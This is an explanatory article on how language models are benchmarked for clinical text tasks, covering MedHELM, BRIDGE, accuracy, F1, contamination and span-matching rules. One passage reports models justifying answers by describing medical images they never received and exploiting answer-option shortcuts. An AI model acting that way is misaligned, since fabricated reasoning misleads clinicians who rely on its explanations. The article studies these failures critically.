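# Comparing language models on clinical text tasks: accuracy, BLEU and the limits of automatic summary scores

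## What a clinical language benchmark consists of

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text it receives. Hospitals, researchers and software firms want to use these models for medical tasks such as finding a diagnosis in a note, assigning billing codes and drafting the account of a hospital stay. Dozens of models could do this work, new ones appear every few weeks, and nobody has enough clinicians to test them all by hand, so people usually compare them with a benchmark. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with an associated scoring procedure. The scores are comparable because every model gets the same items and is scored by the same rule. A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks that researchers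 report together.

Most comparisons involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. Scores usually run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, which makes results from different tasks look more alike than they are. For example, a score of 0.7 for labelling notes is calculated quite differently from a score of 0.7 for summarising them.

### The parts of an item

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the items in its suite, MedHELM, as having four parts. The context is the raw text the model receives, such as a clinical note or a patient's message. The prompt is the instruction. The metric is the scoring rule, which the researchers choose in advance. The reference, which is optional, is an answer or summary, normally produced by a person, that the metric compares with the model's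 output.

The context has to end before the record reveals the answer. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the record already lists the antibiotics that doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis, the model can infer the answer from the treatment.

Much of the text in prompts specifies the answer's format. The prompt for CLEAR, a MedHELM benchmark on patients' histories, requires the model to respond with A, B or C and no other text, punctuation or symbols. This is because CLEAR is scored by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. Under a strict version of that rule, "B, no such history" is marked wrong even when B is correct.

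*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) handles badly formatted answers differently. On tasks with a fixed set of labels, it replaces an unreadable answer with a random label, and on most other tasks it counts the answer as empty. A model that ignores the format on a yes-or-no task therefore still scores about half by chance. In both suites, the score depends partly on whether the model follows instructions and partly on what it can find in the text.

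A prompt can also include worked examples. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the instruction and the text. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved items first. BRIDGE uses five, drawn at random from outside the test set. Neither method trains the model further.

Reference answers vary a good deal in quality. Some come from panels of experts and others from billing codes already in the patient's chart. For a question such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the answer comes from the patient's later records. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write question-answer pairs about referral letters, and experts then reviewed, corrected and filtered the pairs, keeping 1,057.

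The reference for a summary is often what a clinician wrote for colleagues at the time. Bedi and colleagues found that some of their reference summaries of radiology reports contained facts from elsewhere in the patient's record, which the models had never received and could have reproduced only by guessing. One MedHELM benchmark, NoteExtract, has no reference. The model rearranges a Nigerian health worker's care plan into set fields, and the graders check the result for accuracy, structure and clarity.

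### One discharge note, four tasks

A hospital writes a discharge note when a patient leaves. Bedi and colleagues give a very short example, in which a 71-year-old man with hypertension and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) came in short of breath and improved with bronchodilators, which widen the airways. Researchers could build at least four tasks from this note.

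In the CLEAR format, the model labels the patient's history of a given condition as present, absent or uncertain, based on the note. For COPD, the reference answer here would be A, for yes. Only one of the three answers is right, so exact match works well, and the model's score is the share of notes it labels correctly.

When the task is to mark the drugs and diagnoses in a clinical text, the reference is a list, such as COPD, hypertension and bronchodilators. Suppose a model returns the two diagnoses but misses the drug. Exact match on the whole list would give it zero, the same as a model that returned nonsense. Researchers therefore compute precision, the share of the model's findings that are right (here 2 out of 2), and recall, the share of the true items that it found (2 out of 3). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.8.

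MedHELM uses this note for a related task, in which the model assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The reference answer is J44.1 and I10. J44.1 means COPD with an acute worsening, which the note never states explicitly, so the model has to infer it from the breathlessness and the treatment.

**Answer a question about it.** The right scoring method depends on the question. "Was acute kidney injury present on admission?", from the MedHELM benchmark CDI-QA, has a yes-or-no answer, so exact match is enough. If the answer is a quantity, the scoring rule needs some tolerance. MedCalc-Bench, in which models calculate clinical values from a note, accepts continuous values within a range. If the question is how the hospital treated the man's breathlessness, "with bronchodilators" and "drugs to open the airways" are both correct but have no words in common.

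In MIMIC-BHC, another part of MedHELM, the model condenses a discharge note into a "brief hospital course", a summary of what happened during the stay. The reference is the clinician's own version. One model might report that the COPD flared up and settled with treatment. A second might leave out the hypertension, and a third might add a course of steroids that the patient never received. A doctor could quickly rank these summaries, but a test for identical text would fail all three.

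The remaining options are to count the words that the summary shares with the reference, as BLEU and ROUGE do in different ways, or to have it graded. In their suite, Wu and colleagues use ROUGE as the main score for summaries and open answers, and also compute BLEU. In theirs, Bedi and colleagues use a jury of three language models, each of which rates the output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

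### Where the texts come from

Medical exams are the easiest source of benchmark questions. The examiner has already tidied the case, included the information the candidate needs and made one option the best. MedQA has 12,723 English questions from US medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA has over 194,000 from Indian medical entrance exams. Research abstracts are nearly as convenient because they are edited prose that anyone can download. PubMedQA pairs abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, with questions answered yes, no or maybe.

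Clinicians write the notes in electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records of patients' care, in a hurry and for people who already know the context. The notes are full of abbreviations and local shorthand, and sometimes contradict themselves. The records are also long. Liu and colleagues built a summarisation task from hospital records that averaged 1,787 words, and a task on writing instructions for patients from records that averaged 3,037 words. For the summarisation task, they started with 1,000 records and kept 382 after dropping those with no discharge summary and having experts filter the rest.

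Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Much of the field relies on MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Researchers need credentials to use it. Other hospitals mostly don't share their notes. Bedi and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that only 5% of language model evaluations in health care use data from real records.

Another drawback of easily available text is contamination. If a test item was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of deriving one. McKinney and colleagues note that published case reports are a tempting source but carry this risk, and that benchmarks can also end up in training data once they are public.

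Wu and colleagues checked for contamination by cutting each test item off at five points and having each model predict the next five tokens (words or pieces of words). They flagged an item if the model predicted all five tokens exactly at three or more points. Most tasks appeared uncontaminated, although the check would miss a model that had learned the answers without memorising the wording.

### From shared tasks to suites

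Before general-purpose models, clinical benchmarks were often competitions, or "shared tasks". The best known series is i2b2, later renamed n2c2, the National NLP (natural language processing) Clinical Challenges. The organisers had annotators mark up a set of de-identified notes, released part of it for training, and scored each team's system on the rest. The problem changed from one edition to the next, and a system was expected to handle only the problem set that year. These problems included removing names and other identifiers in 2006, extracting medications in 2009, finding risk factors for heart disease in 2014, and finding adverse drug events in 2018.

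BLURB, a benchmark from the early 2020s, combined several biomedical tasks so that researchers could compare models across all of them. Its texts came from the research literature, not patient records, and researchers still trained each model separately for each task.

A general-purpose model can attempt every task from a written instruction, without being trained for each one. Early comparisons of these models in medicine still borrowed their tasks from BLURB and its predecessor BLUE, a practice Liu and colleagues criticized in 2024. For their own suite, ClinicBench, they tested 22 models on 17 datasets, six of them new and closer to clinical work. They also listed the scores of systems trained for the individual tasks, where these existed, a useful practice that later suites have mostly dropped.

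The competition data are still used, and about a dozen of BRIDGE's 87 tasks come from i2b2 and n2c2, with a prompt replacing the original training stage. More recent benchmarks, such as MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, have models carry out multi-step work inside a record system rather than process single texts.

### MedHELM and BRIDGE

The two suites differ in almost every design choice.

| | MedHELM | BRIDGE |
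|---|---|---|
| Size | 37 benchmarks | 87 tasks from 59 clinical sources |
| Organised by | Medical work: 5 categories, 22 subcategories, 121 tasks | Language task: 8 types |
| Languages | English | Nine, including English (35 tasks), Chinese (16) and Spanish (14) |
| Test items | Up to about 1,000 per benchmark | 138,472 in total |
| Access to data | 16 public, 7 on application, 14 private | Public or on application |
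| Models in the paper | 9 | 95 |
| Prompting | One standard prompt per benchmark | Zero-shot, step-by-step reasoning, and five-shot |
| Main score for free text | Jury of three models | ROUGE |

Bedi and colleagues listed the tasks that people in health care do, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, before looking for data. A review by 29 clinicians from 14 specialties expanded the list from 98 tasks to 121. The team then found or built at least one benchmark for each of the 22 subcategories. Coverage is thin in places. Fifteen subcategories have a single benchmark, and the smallest benchmark, on replies to mental health patients, has 67 items.

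By their descriptions, 20 of the 37 benchmarks use exact match, 13 go to the jury, and four have rules of their own, such as running a database query that the model wrote and checking the result. (The paper's own tally of 13 open-ended and 22 closed-ended benchmarks adds up to 35, and it does not account for the other two.)

Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, partly to keep test items out of training data. Outsiders cannot inspect them and can only submit a model for the MedHELM team to run. The paper describes the nine models as frontier models, but the newest dates from February 2025 and none would qualify now.

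Wu and colleagues instead built BRIDGE by starting with existing data and deriving the tasks from it. They searched the literature, past competitions and online repositories for clinical text that other researchers could obtain, and required at least 200 samples per dataset. They kept the original labels and did not have clinicians recheck them. The eight types of task include classification, entity recognition, coding, question answering and summarisation. BRIDGE is therefore much easier for others to reproduce, but it inherits any mistakes the original annotators made.

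The two papers also differ on what is in BRIDGE. It includes real patient records, although Bedi and colleagues write that it "does not use real-world patient records". Its datasets include MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and the i2b2 and n2c2 notes, and both suites have a task on writing the brief hospital course from MIMIC-IV. Wu and colleagues report that 68 of BRIDGE's tasks come from health records or clinical case reports and the other 19 from online consultations between patients and doctors. At most 68 tasks use patient records, because case reports are articles that doctors write for publication.

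Grouping MedHELM with suites that contain "limited amounts of EHR data" is not entirely fair either. At least 19 of its 37 benchmarks use health records, counting 12 of the new ones and the seven that require an application.

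## Classification and reasoning questions: what accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. Wu and colleagues use it as the main score for classification, for inference between two texts and for judging how similar two texts are. MedHELM's exact-match scores measure the same thing. However, most conditions are absent from most notes, so a model can get many items right just by answering that the condition is absent.

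### Fifty notes in a thousand

Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes mention a condition and the task is to find them. A program that answers "no" every time is right about the other 950 notes, so its accuracy is 95%. A second program finds 40 of the 50 but raises 60 false alarms. It gets 40 + 890 notes right, an accuracy of 93%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it below the first program, even though the first program found none of the 50 notes.

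Precision, recall and F1 don't count correct "no" answers. The detector flagged 100 notes, of which 40 mention the condition, so its precision is 0.40. It found 40 of the 50 notes that mention the condition, so its recall is 0.80. F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 80 / (80 + 60 + 10), or 0.53.

| | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
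| Hits | 0 | 40 |
| Misses | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Correct "no" answers | 950 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1 over "yes" and "no" | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Micro-F1 over "yes" and "no" | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The last two rows treat "yes" and "no" as separate labels and combine them into one F1 score. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each label and takes the mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging adds up the hits, false alarms and misses across both labels and computes F1 from the totals.

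Wu and colleagues compute accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1 for their classification tasks. When every item gets exactly one label, micro-F1 always equals accuracy, because each mistake is a false alarm for one label and a miss for another. On those tasks, only macro-F1 adds information beyond accuracy. However, if a label has only five test items, one lucky guess can move the whole macro-F1 score.

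F1 depends on how common the condition is in the test set. If the benchmark had 500 notes with the condition and 500 without, and the same detector still found 80% of the true cases and wrongly flagged about 6% of the others, its precision would rise to 0.93 and its F1 to 0.86. In a hospital where one note in twenty mentions the condition, its F1 would still be 0.53.

F1 also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Someone screening for sepsis would read 60 extra notes to avoid missing ten patients, but someone assigning billing codes might not accept the same trade-off. For a specific use, reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than combining them into one number.

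### From a reply to a label

A language model returns text, which a script has to turn into a label. The script typically trims spaces and punctuation, searches for one of the allowed answers and compares what it finds with the reference.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether badly formatted replies count as wrong, as under exact match, or get a random label, as in BRIDGE. On a yes-or-no task, a model that gives a readable reply 80% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases scores 72% if unreadable replies count as wrong. If they get a random label, half of them turn out right and the model scores 82%. Wu and colleagues publish each model's share of valid replies. The share is lower for several of the smaller and medically trained models, so formatting explains part of their low scores on BRIDGE.

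A second model can also extract the answers. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to extract a "yes" or "no" from each reply. This recovers answers buried in a sentence, but any extraction errors affect the score.

Refusals are hard to score under all of these rules. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave several models 175 questions about medical images with the images removed. Random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, because it often declined to answer, while GPT-5 scored 37.7%. A sensible doctor would also decline to diagnose from a missing scan, but accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model scores better if it always guesses.

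A forced answer format may also change the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their protocol made the model choose A, B, C or D and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five general-purpose models on 17 scenarios. They ran 1,275 trials in the exam format and 850 with patient-style messages, and attributed the failures to the format. Their study weakens the original result but does not overturn it, because it used few scenarios and did not test ChatGPT Health.

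A more natural format does not always help the model either. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% on multi-turn conversations with a patient. In a conversation, the model has to come up with the right questions, which the writer of a case has already asked.

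### Exams, inference and calculation

Benchmark builders use "reasoning" for tasks that have little in common. The most familiar are exam questions, such as those in MedQA. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports a best accuracy of about 99% on that benchmark.

In natural language inference, the model gets two texts and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the discharge note of the man with COPD implies "The patient has a lung disease" and contradicts "The patient has healthy lungs". The note does not establish whether "The patient smokes" is true, though it may well be, and a model that relies on what is usually true of COPD patients will classify this statement incorrectly.

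DeepSeek-R1 had the best zero-shot score on BRIDGE's inference tasks, 87.6. The best on its classification tasks was 70.9, from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both are well above BRIDGE's best overall zero-shot score of 44.8, because the overall score also averages in harder tasks and other metrics. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) compared that overall score with about 92 on exams. The higher inference score doesn't show that inference is the easier skill, because the score from guessing depends on the labels. With three equally common labels, guessing scores about 33%. The classification tasks differ in how many labels they have and how often each label occurs, so judging how good 70.9 is requires knowing what a constant answer would score on each task.

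Both models came out in 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, helped only 11 of BRIDGE's 95 models, and only slightly. Gu and colleagues got a similar result on about 100 medical image questions, where accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, a small model. Models trained to reason at length did better on BRIDGE than older ones, though the newer models may have improved for other reasons.

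Calculation questions are harder to get right by guessing. In MedCalc-Bench, the model has to find the right values in a note, choose the formula and do the arithmetic, and it is scored only on the final number. One standard formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. It multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by the weight in kilograms, and divides by 72 times the creatinine level in the blood. For a man of 71 who weighs 70 kg and has a level of 1.2, the answer is 69 × 70 / 86.4, or about 56 millilitres a minute. If the note also contains last year's creatinine level and the model uses that instead, its answer will be wrong even if it chooses the right formula and does the arithmetic correctly.

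MedHELM's nine models all struggled with this benchmark. The same team separately tested three small open models, which scored between 0.01 and 0.09 on it, compared with 0.19 to 0.41 on Medbullets, a set of exam-style questions. For those three, a decent exam score didn't indicate whether a model could calculate a dose-relevant number from a note. None of the models in either group is recent, and their scores shouldn't be taken as a limit on what language models can calculate.

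### What a near-ceiling test can no longer separate

Spain holds parallel entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 exams. They ran each of these six setups once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, for a total of 12 configurations.

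The best configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly, or 94.8%. The researchers also had complete results from human candidates for 828 of the questions. All 12 configurations answered 668 of those 828 correctly, so only the other 160 can separate them in the ranking. A better model could improve on the best configuration only on the 44 questions it missed, and if the answer key is wrong on any of those, a correct answer would still be marked wrong.

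So the exam can still identify a weak model, but it can't measure the differences between strong ones or show whether a new version is better than the last. Gong and colleagues already called these exams saturated in a review of 39 medical benchmarks, which covered literature found up to August 2025. They reported that leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

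A comparison in Nature Medicine, summarised by the market research firm EMARKETER in *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, suggests that a saturated test can hide differences between models. On US licensing questions, Gemini led with 97.4%, and the specialist tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, Gemini scored 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, and the two specialist tools scored just above 60%. The gap between Gemini and UpToDate was 9 points on the first test and 18 on the second. The tests use different scoring methods, so these gaps aren't directly comparable, but the change of leader doesn't depend on comparing points across tests.

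High exam scores also mean something different for a model than for a person. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared how many candidates got each question right with how many model configurations did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that people and models found the same questions hard. Some of the gap is a ceiling effect, because the models did so well that most questions tied. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but had a uniform advantage, and got 0.63. The correlation for the real models was well below that, so some of what makes a question hard for people doesn't make it hard for models, and vice versa. An examiner who knows that a person scored 95% can infer a good deal about which easier questions that person would get right, but the same inference is much less reliable for a model.

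### Questions from the training data

A correct answer can be misleading evidence of a model's medical ability. The question may have appeared in the training data, or the model may have used a shortcut that requires no medical reasoning.

Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence, after scoring below the general-purpose models, argued on LinkedIn that the benchmarks were unreliable. Its first objection was contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test questions in training. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable because the MedQA questions have been public for years.

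Some arithmetic shows how much contamination it would take. Suppose Gemini was really only as good as OpenEvidence, at 89.6%, and owed the rest of its 97.4% to memorised answers. Memorising a question that it would have got right anyway gains nothing, so the extra 7.8 points have to come out of the 10.4% of questions that it would have missed. If it memorised questions at random, it would need to have memorised three quarters of the test. That is a lot, though not impossible for a public test set. (The calculation also assumes that OpenEvidence's own underlying model had memorised none of it.)

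The cleanest check for contamination is to use questions that are newer than the model. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models before anyone sat the January 2026 Spanish exams, so the models can't have memorised those questions in training. The best of them still scored 94.8%. Contamination may well inflate particular scores, but it is not the main reason frontier models do well on medical exams.

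New exams come only once a year, and hospitals can't keep producing freshly labelled notes. MedHELM's private datasets are the alternative. Its developers point out that comparing a model's results on private and public data gives an estimate of how well the public results generalise to unseen text. The comparison is fair only if the private tasks are about as hard as the public ones.

### Right answers without the image

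Gu and colleagues looked for shortcuts by damaging the questions and measuring how the scores changed. In the 2025 version of their study, they tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with medical images, from benchmarks named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. Nature Medicine published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

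In the study's first test, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. Much of this difference comes from the benchmarks. Clinicians who reviewed them for the study agreed that the JAMA questions are mostly solvable from text, and when the text is enough, answering without the image is not a flaw in the model.

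The team therefore picked the 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on these questions, except in the last column, which covers a separate set of 40 questions whose images the researchers swapped.

| Model | With image | No image | No image, options reordered | No image, all wrong options replaced | Image swapped (before → after) |
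|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Without the image, GPT-5 got 66 of 175 questions right, where guessing would get about 35. For the column with replaced options, the researchers swapped the wrong options, one at a time, for irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell at each step and reached chance once all four were replaced, so the original set of options must have been helping it. Either the model had memorised which answer belongs to that set, or it had learned something about how examiners choose wrong answers to go with a right one. The results don't show which. With the image present, the same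 replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become absurd.

The evidence from reordering is weaker. Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly after the researchers shuffled the options, and they took this as a sign that it relied on the position of answers. With the image, it answered eight more correctly after the same shuffle, which they attributed partly to chance. The two changes are similar in size, so chance could partly explain the drop as well.

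For the last column, the researchers replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option, so that the wrong option became the right answer. Accuracy dropped by 24 to 34 points for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read, and they report no doctors' scores on the altered questions. GPT-5 gave the new answer about half the time, so it was using the image to some extent. The drop is large, but it is uncertain how much of it is due to a shortcut.

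The team also read the models' explanations. In some cases a model gave the right answer and justified it by describing an image it had never received. A plausible explanation therefore does not prove that the model used the evidence.

The six models were already out of date when the article appeared. Newer models had superseded all of them by early 2026, and the two weakest, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, date from 2024. The study's results don't suggest that the problem disappears as models improve, since GPT-5 did no better than the older o3 at avoiding lucky answers on questions without images, but those two models are only about a generation apart.

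The Spanish study provides a partial check on later models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 did worse on questions with images than on other questions, even when the models received the images (odds ratio 0.33), and much worse when they didn't (odds ratio 0.11). At these odds ratios, a model that answers 95% of other questions correctly would answer about 86% of the image questions correctly with the image and 68% without it. So these models depend on images but can also answer many image questions without them, much as GPT-5 did on the full NEJM set. The study did not repeat the shuffling, the replaced options or the swapped images.

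The study did test one shortcut that works on text alone, choosing the longest option. Doing so every time would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams, and a classifier that used only such surface features did no better. If the models had relied on these features, they should have done better on questions where the features point to the right answer, but the researchers found no clear sign of that (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.04).

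For a benchmark built from notes, the equivalent of removing the image is asking the question without the note. In the example of the 1,000 notes, this test alone would have shown that high accuracy doesn't require reading them, because the program that always answers "no" scores 95% with or without the notes.

### The same patient in different words

A doctor's advice shouldn't change because a patient writes "I think maybe my chest hurts, sort of". Gourabathina and colleagues built MedPerturb to check whether a model's advice does. After removing cases where gender matters medically, they took 100 cases, half of them summaries of cancer patients with a question and half posts from an online forum where doctors answer. Llama-3-8B rewrote each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedging words, and adding exclamations and intensifiers. For another 100 cases,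 GPT-4 turned a written vignette into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and then into a summary of what the patient said. Including the originals, the dataset has 800 texts.

Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need a test or referral. Three medical students from a group of 36 answered the same questions. There is no answer key, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy.

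The team concludes that changes of gender and style affect models more than people, and that changes of format affect people more than models. The researchers measured consistency under the gender and style changes by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the rewritten one. It was higher for the students in nearly every comparison. But the conclusion about gender and style needs care, because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, and mutual information is bound to be low when answers are so one-sided. A model that answers "no" to every text has a mutual information of zero, even though its answers never change. If it answers "yes" 2% of the time, the maximum is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reader who answers "yes" half the time.

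For the format changes, the team counted how many recommendations flipped. A model that nearly always gives the same recommendation looks very stable by that measure, so part of the contrast between the two findings may come from the change of measure. The same problem arose in the example of the 50 notes in 1,000, and it recurs here even though the study was designed to move away from accuracy.

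The effect of format on the students is easier to trust because it shows up in their plain averages. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often, and tests or referrals about 20% less often, when they read the summaries instead of the original vignettes. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out something important. If so, the clinical content changed along with the format, and the students were right to change their advice. Hedging raises a similar doubt, since a patient's uncertainty about a symptom is also information for the doctor. The models in the study are also several generations old.

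Two inference tasks in BRIDGE can serve as a rewording test with an answer key. MedNLI is in English, and RuMedNLI is a full Russian translation of it. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested scored lower on the Russian version. Translation errors could explain some of the difference, but the questions and correct answers are otherwise the same.

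## Entity recognition and coding: what counts as a match

In entity recognition, a model marks each stretch of text, or span, that mentions something of interest, such as a disease, a drug or a dose, and labels its type. In a classification task, a script only has to check whether the model chose the right answer from a fixed list. A span can begin and end anywhere in the note, so a model can also be nearly right, and the scoring script needs a rule for whether to count near matches.

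### One sentence scored twice

Suppose the reference for a clinical note marks three spans: "acute kidney injury", the antibiotic "vancomycin" and its dose, "500 mg". The model returns "kidney injury", "vancomycin" and "500 mg", and wrongly adds "fever". Precision, recall and F1 work as they do for labels, except that the hits, false alarms and misses are spans.

Strict matching requires a predicted span to have the same text and type as the reference span. Overlap matching accepts a span of the right type if it shares at least one word with the reference span.

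| | Strict matching | Overlap matching |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Leaving out the word "acute" lowers F1 by 0.29 under strict matching, which counts the error twice because "kidney injury" is a false alarm and "acute kidney injury" is a miss. The model would have scored higher, with an F1 of 0.67, if it had left out the diagnosis altogether. Overlap matching can be too lenient. In its loosest form, it would give the model as much credit for marking only "injury", or the whole sentence, as for marking the full phrase.

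Whether exact or partial matching is fairer depends on how the spans will be used. A researcher counting patients with kidney injury loses little if "acute" is missing from the span. But a program that removes names before a hospital shares its notes has to get the boundaries right, because hiding a patient's first name and leaving the surname is a failure.

Papers also differ in what they count as a relaxed match. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) count two entities as a match if they have the same type and the text of one contains the text of the other. For BRIDGE, Wu and colleagues compute a "subject-level" F1, which checks only whether the model found the right entity, and an "event-level" F1, which also requires the entity's attributes to be right. BRIDGE's rankings use the event-level score.

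The choice of matching rule can change which model scores highest. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 200 outpatient documents with 5,700 annotated entities.

| Model | Strict F1 | Loose F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
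| MedGemma | 56.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 47.8 | 75.1 |

The looser matching rule raises Qwen's F1 by 27 points and puts Qwen ahead of MedGemma, a medically trained model from Google. Qwen found most of the entities but got many of their boundaries wrong. MedGemma returned only 3,750 entities, so its recall could not have exceeded 66% under any rule that pairs spans one to one. The looser rule also cuts Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 from 6.6 points to 1.8.

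*Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* reports a similar reversal in picking out the important technical terms in patients' notes. GPT-5-mini scored higher than the much smaller Mistral 7B under relaxed matching (0.475 to 0.387), but lower when the match depended on Jaccard similarity (0.243 to 0.338). Jaccard similarity divides what two phrases share by everything that appears in either of them. The standard deviations ran from about 0.04 to 0.09, so neither lead is very secure.

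Trained specialist models also score higher under a looser matching rule. The review *Domain-specific versus general large language models* cites a study in which BioClinicalBERT, a small model trained for the task, scored 0.785 by exact match and 0.901 by relaxed match on the same set of notes. A reader who compared one team's exact score with another team's relaxed score could easily mistake the effect of the matching rule for a better model.

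### Borders that the prompt leaves out

Before annotators mark a set of notes, a project's team writes guidelines that specify whether "acute" is part of the diagnosis, whether a dose is part of the drug, and whether a list of three findings is one entity or three. Medical facts don't settle these questions, and the answers differ between projects. A prompt that only requests "all diagnoses and drugs" doesn't specify which rules the model should follow.

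Many of the errors in the Thai study are wrong guesses of this kind. Models returned "Amlodipine 5mg" where the guidelines called for "Amlodipine", a blood pressure drug. Gemini often merged the interval, duration and amount of a patient's menstruation into one finding where the annotators had marked several. Tangchitnob and colleagues accept that some of these answers are clinically plausible. They considered putting the complete guidelines in the prompt, but expected this to raise the cost without necessarily improving the results.

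In an example from Han and colleagues, the model split a phrase instead. Their annotators marked the Japanese for "superficial dermis" as a single tissue entity, but the model returned "dermis" as tissue and "superficial layer" as a location. The relaxed rule counts "dermis" as a match but still counts "superficial layer" as a false positive.

Annotators who have read the guidelines also disagree. In a German study described in the same review, agreement between annotators was an F1 of 0.868 on pathology reports and 0.720 on radiology reports. A model that scored 0.72 on those radiology reports would agree with the reference about as well as a second annotator did. The general models in that study were small and missed most of the entities, with F1 between 0.178 and 0.228. Unclear borders can't explain scores that low, because the scoring compared entity types and didn't check exact spans.

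Developers train BERT, an earlier kind of language model, to label each piece of the input, so the position of every span is known. A general-purpose model instead writes a list of phrases, and a script has to find each one in the note. If "creatinine" occurs three times, the script can't tell which mention the phrase refers to. If the model corrects a misspelt drug name or expands "AKI" to "acute kidney injury", the phrase isn't in the note.

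Han and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring positions. They compared pairs of label and text within each sentence and merged duplicates, which reduced 15,119 annotated mentions to 12,919 pairs. Merging made little difference for the larger trained models, whose scores rose by at most 0.004 when the repeats were kept.

In the same study, a routine setting, the limit on output tokens, determined whether the larger language models scored above or below BERT. With a limit of 900 tokens, each trained language model ran out of room on 79 to 87 of the 433 test sentences. Those sentences were the densest and held about half of the reference entities. All eight larger models scored below both BERT systems at that limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens (2,600 for one of the eight), all eight scored above both.

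Forcing the output into a valid format, by contrast, hardly helped. It changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine untrained models. For one model that writes out its reasoning before answering, F1 fell from 0.150 to zero because the format prevented it from doing so.

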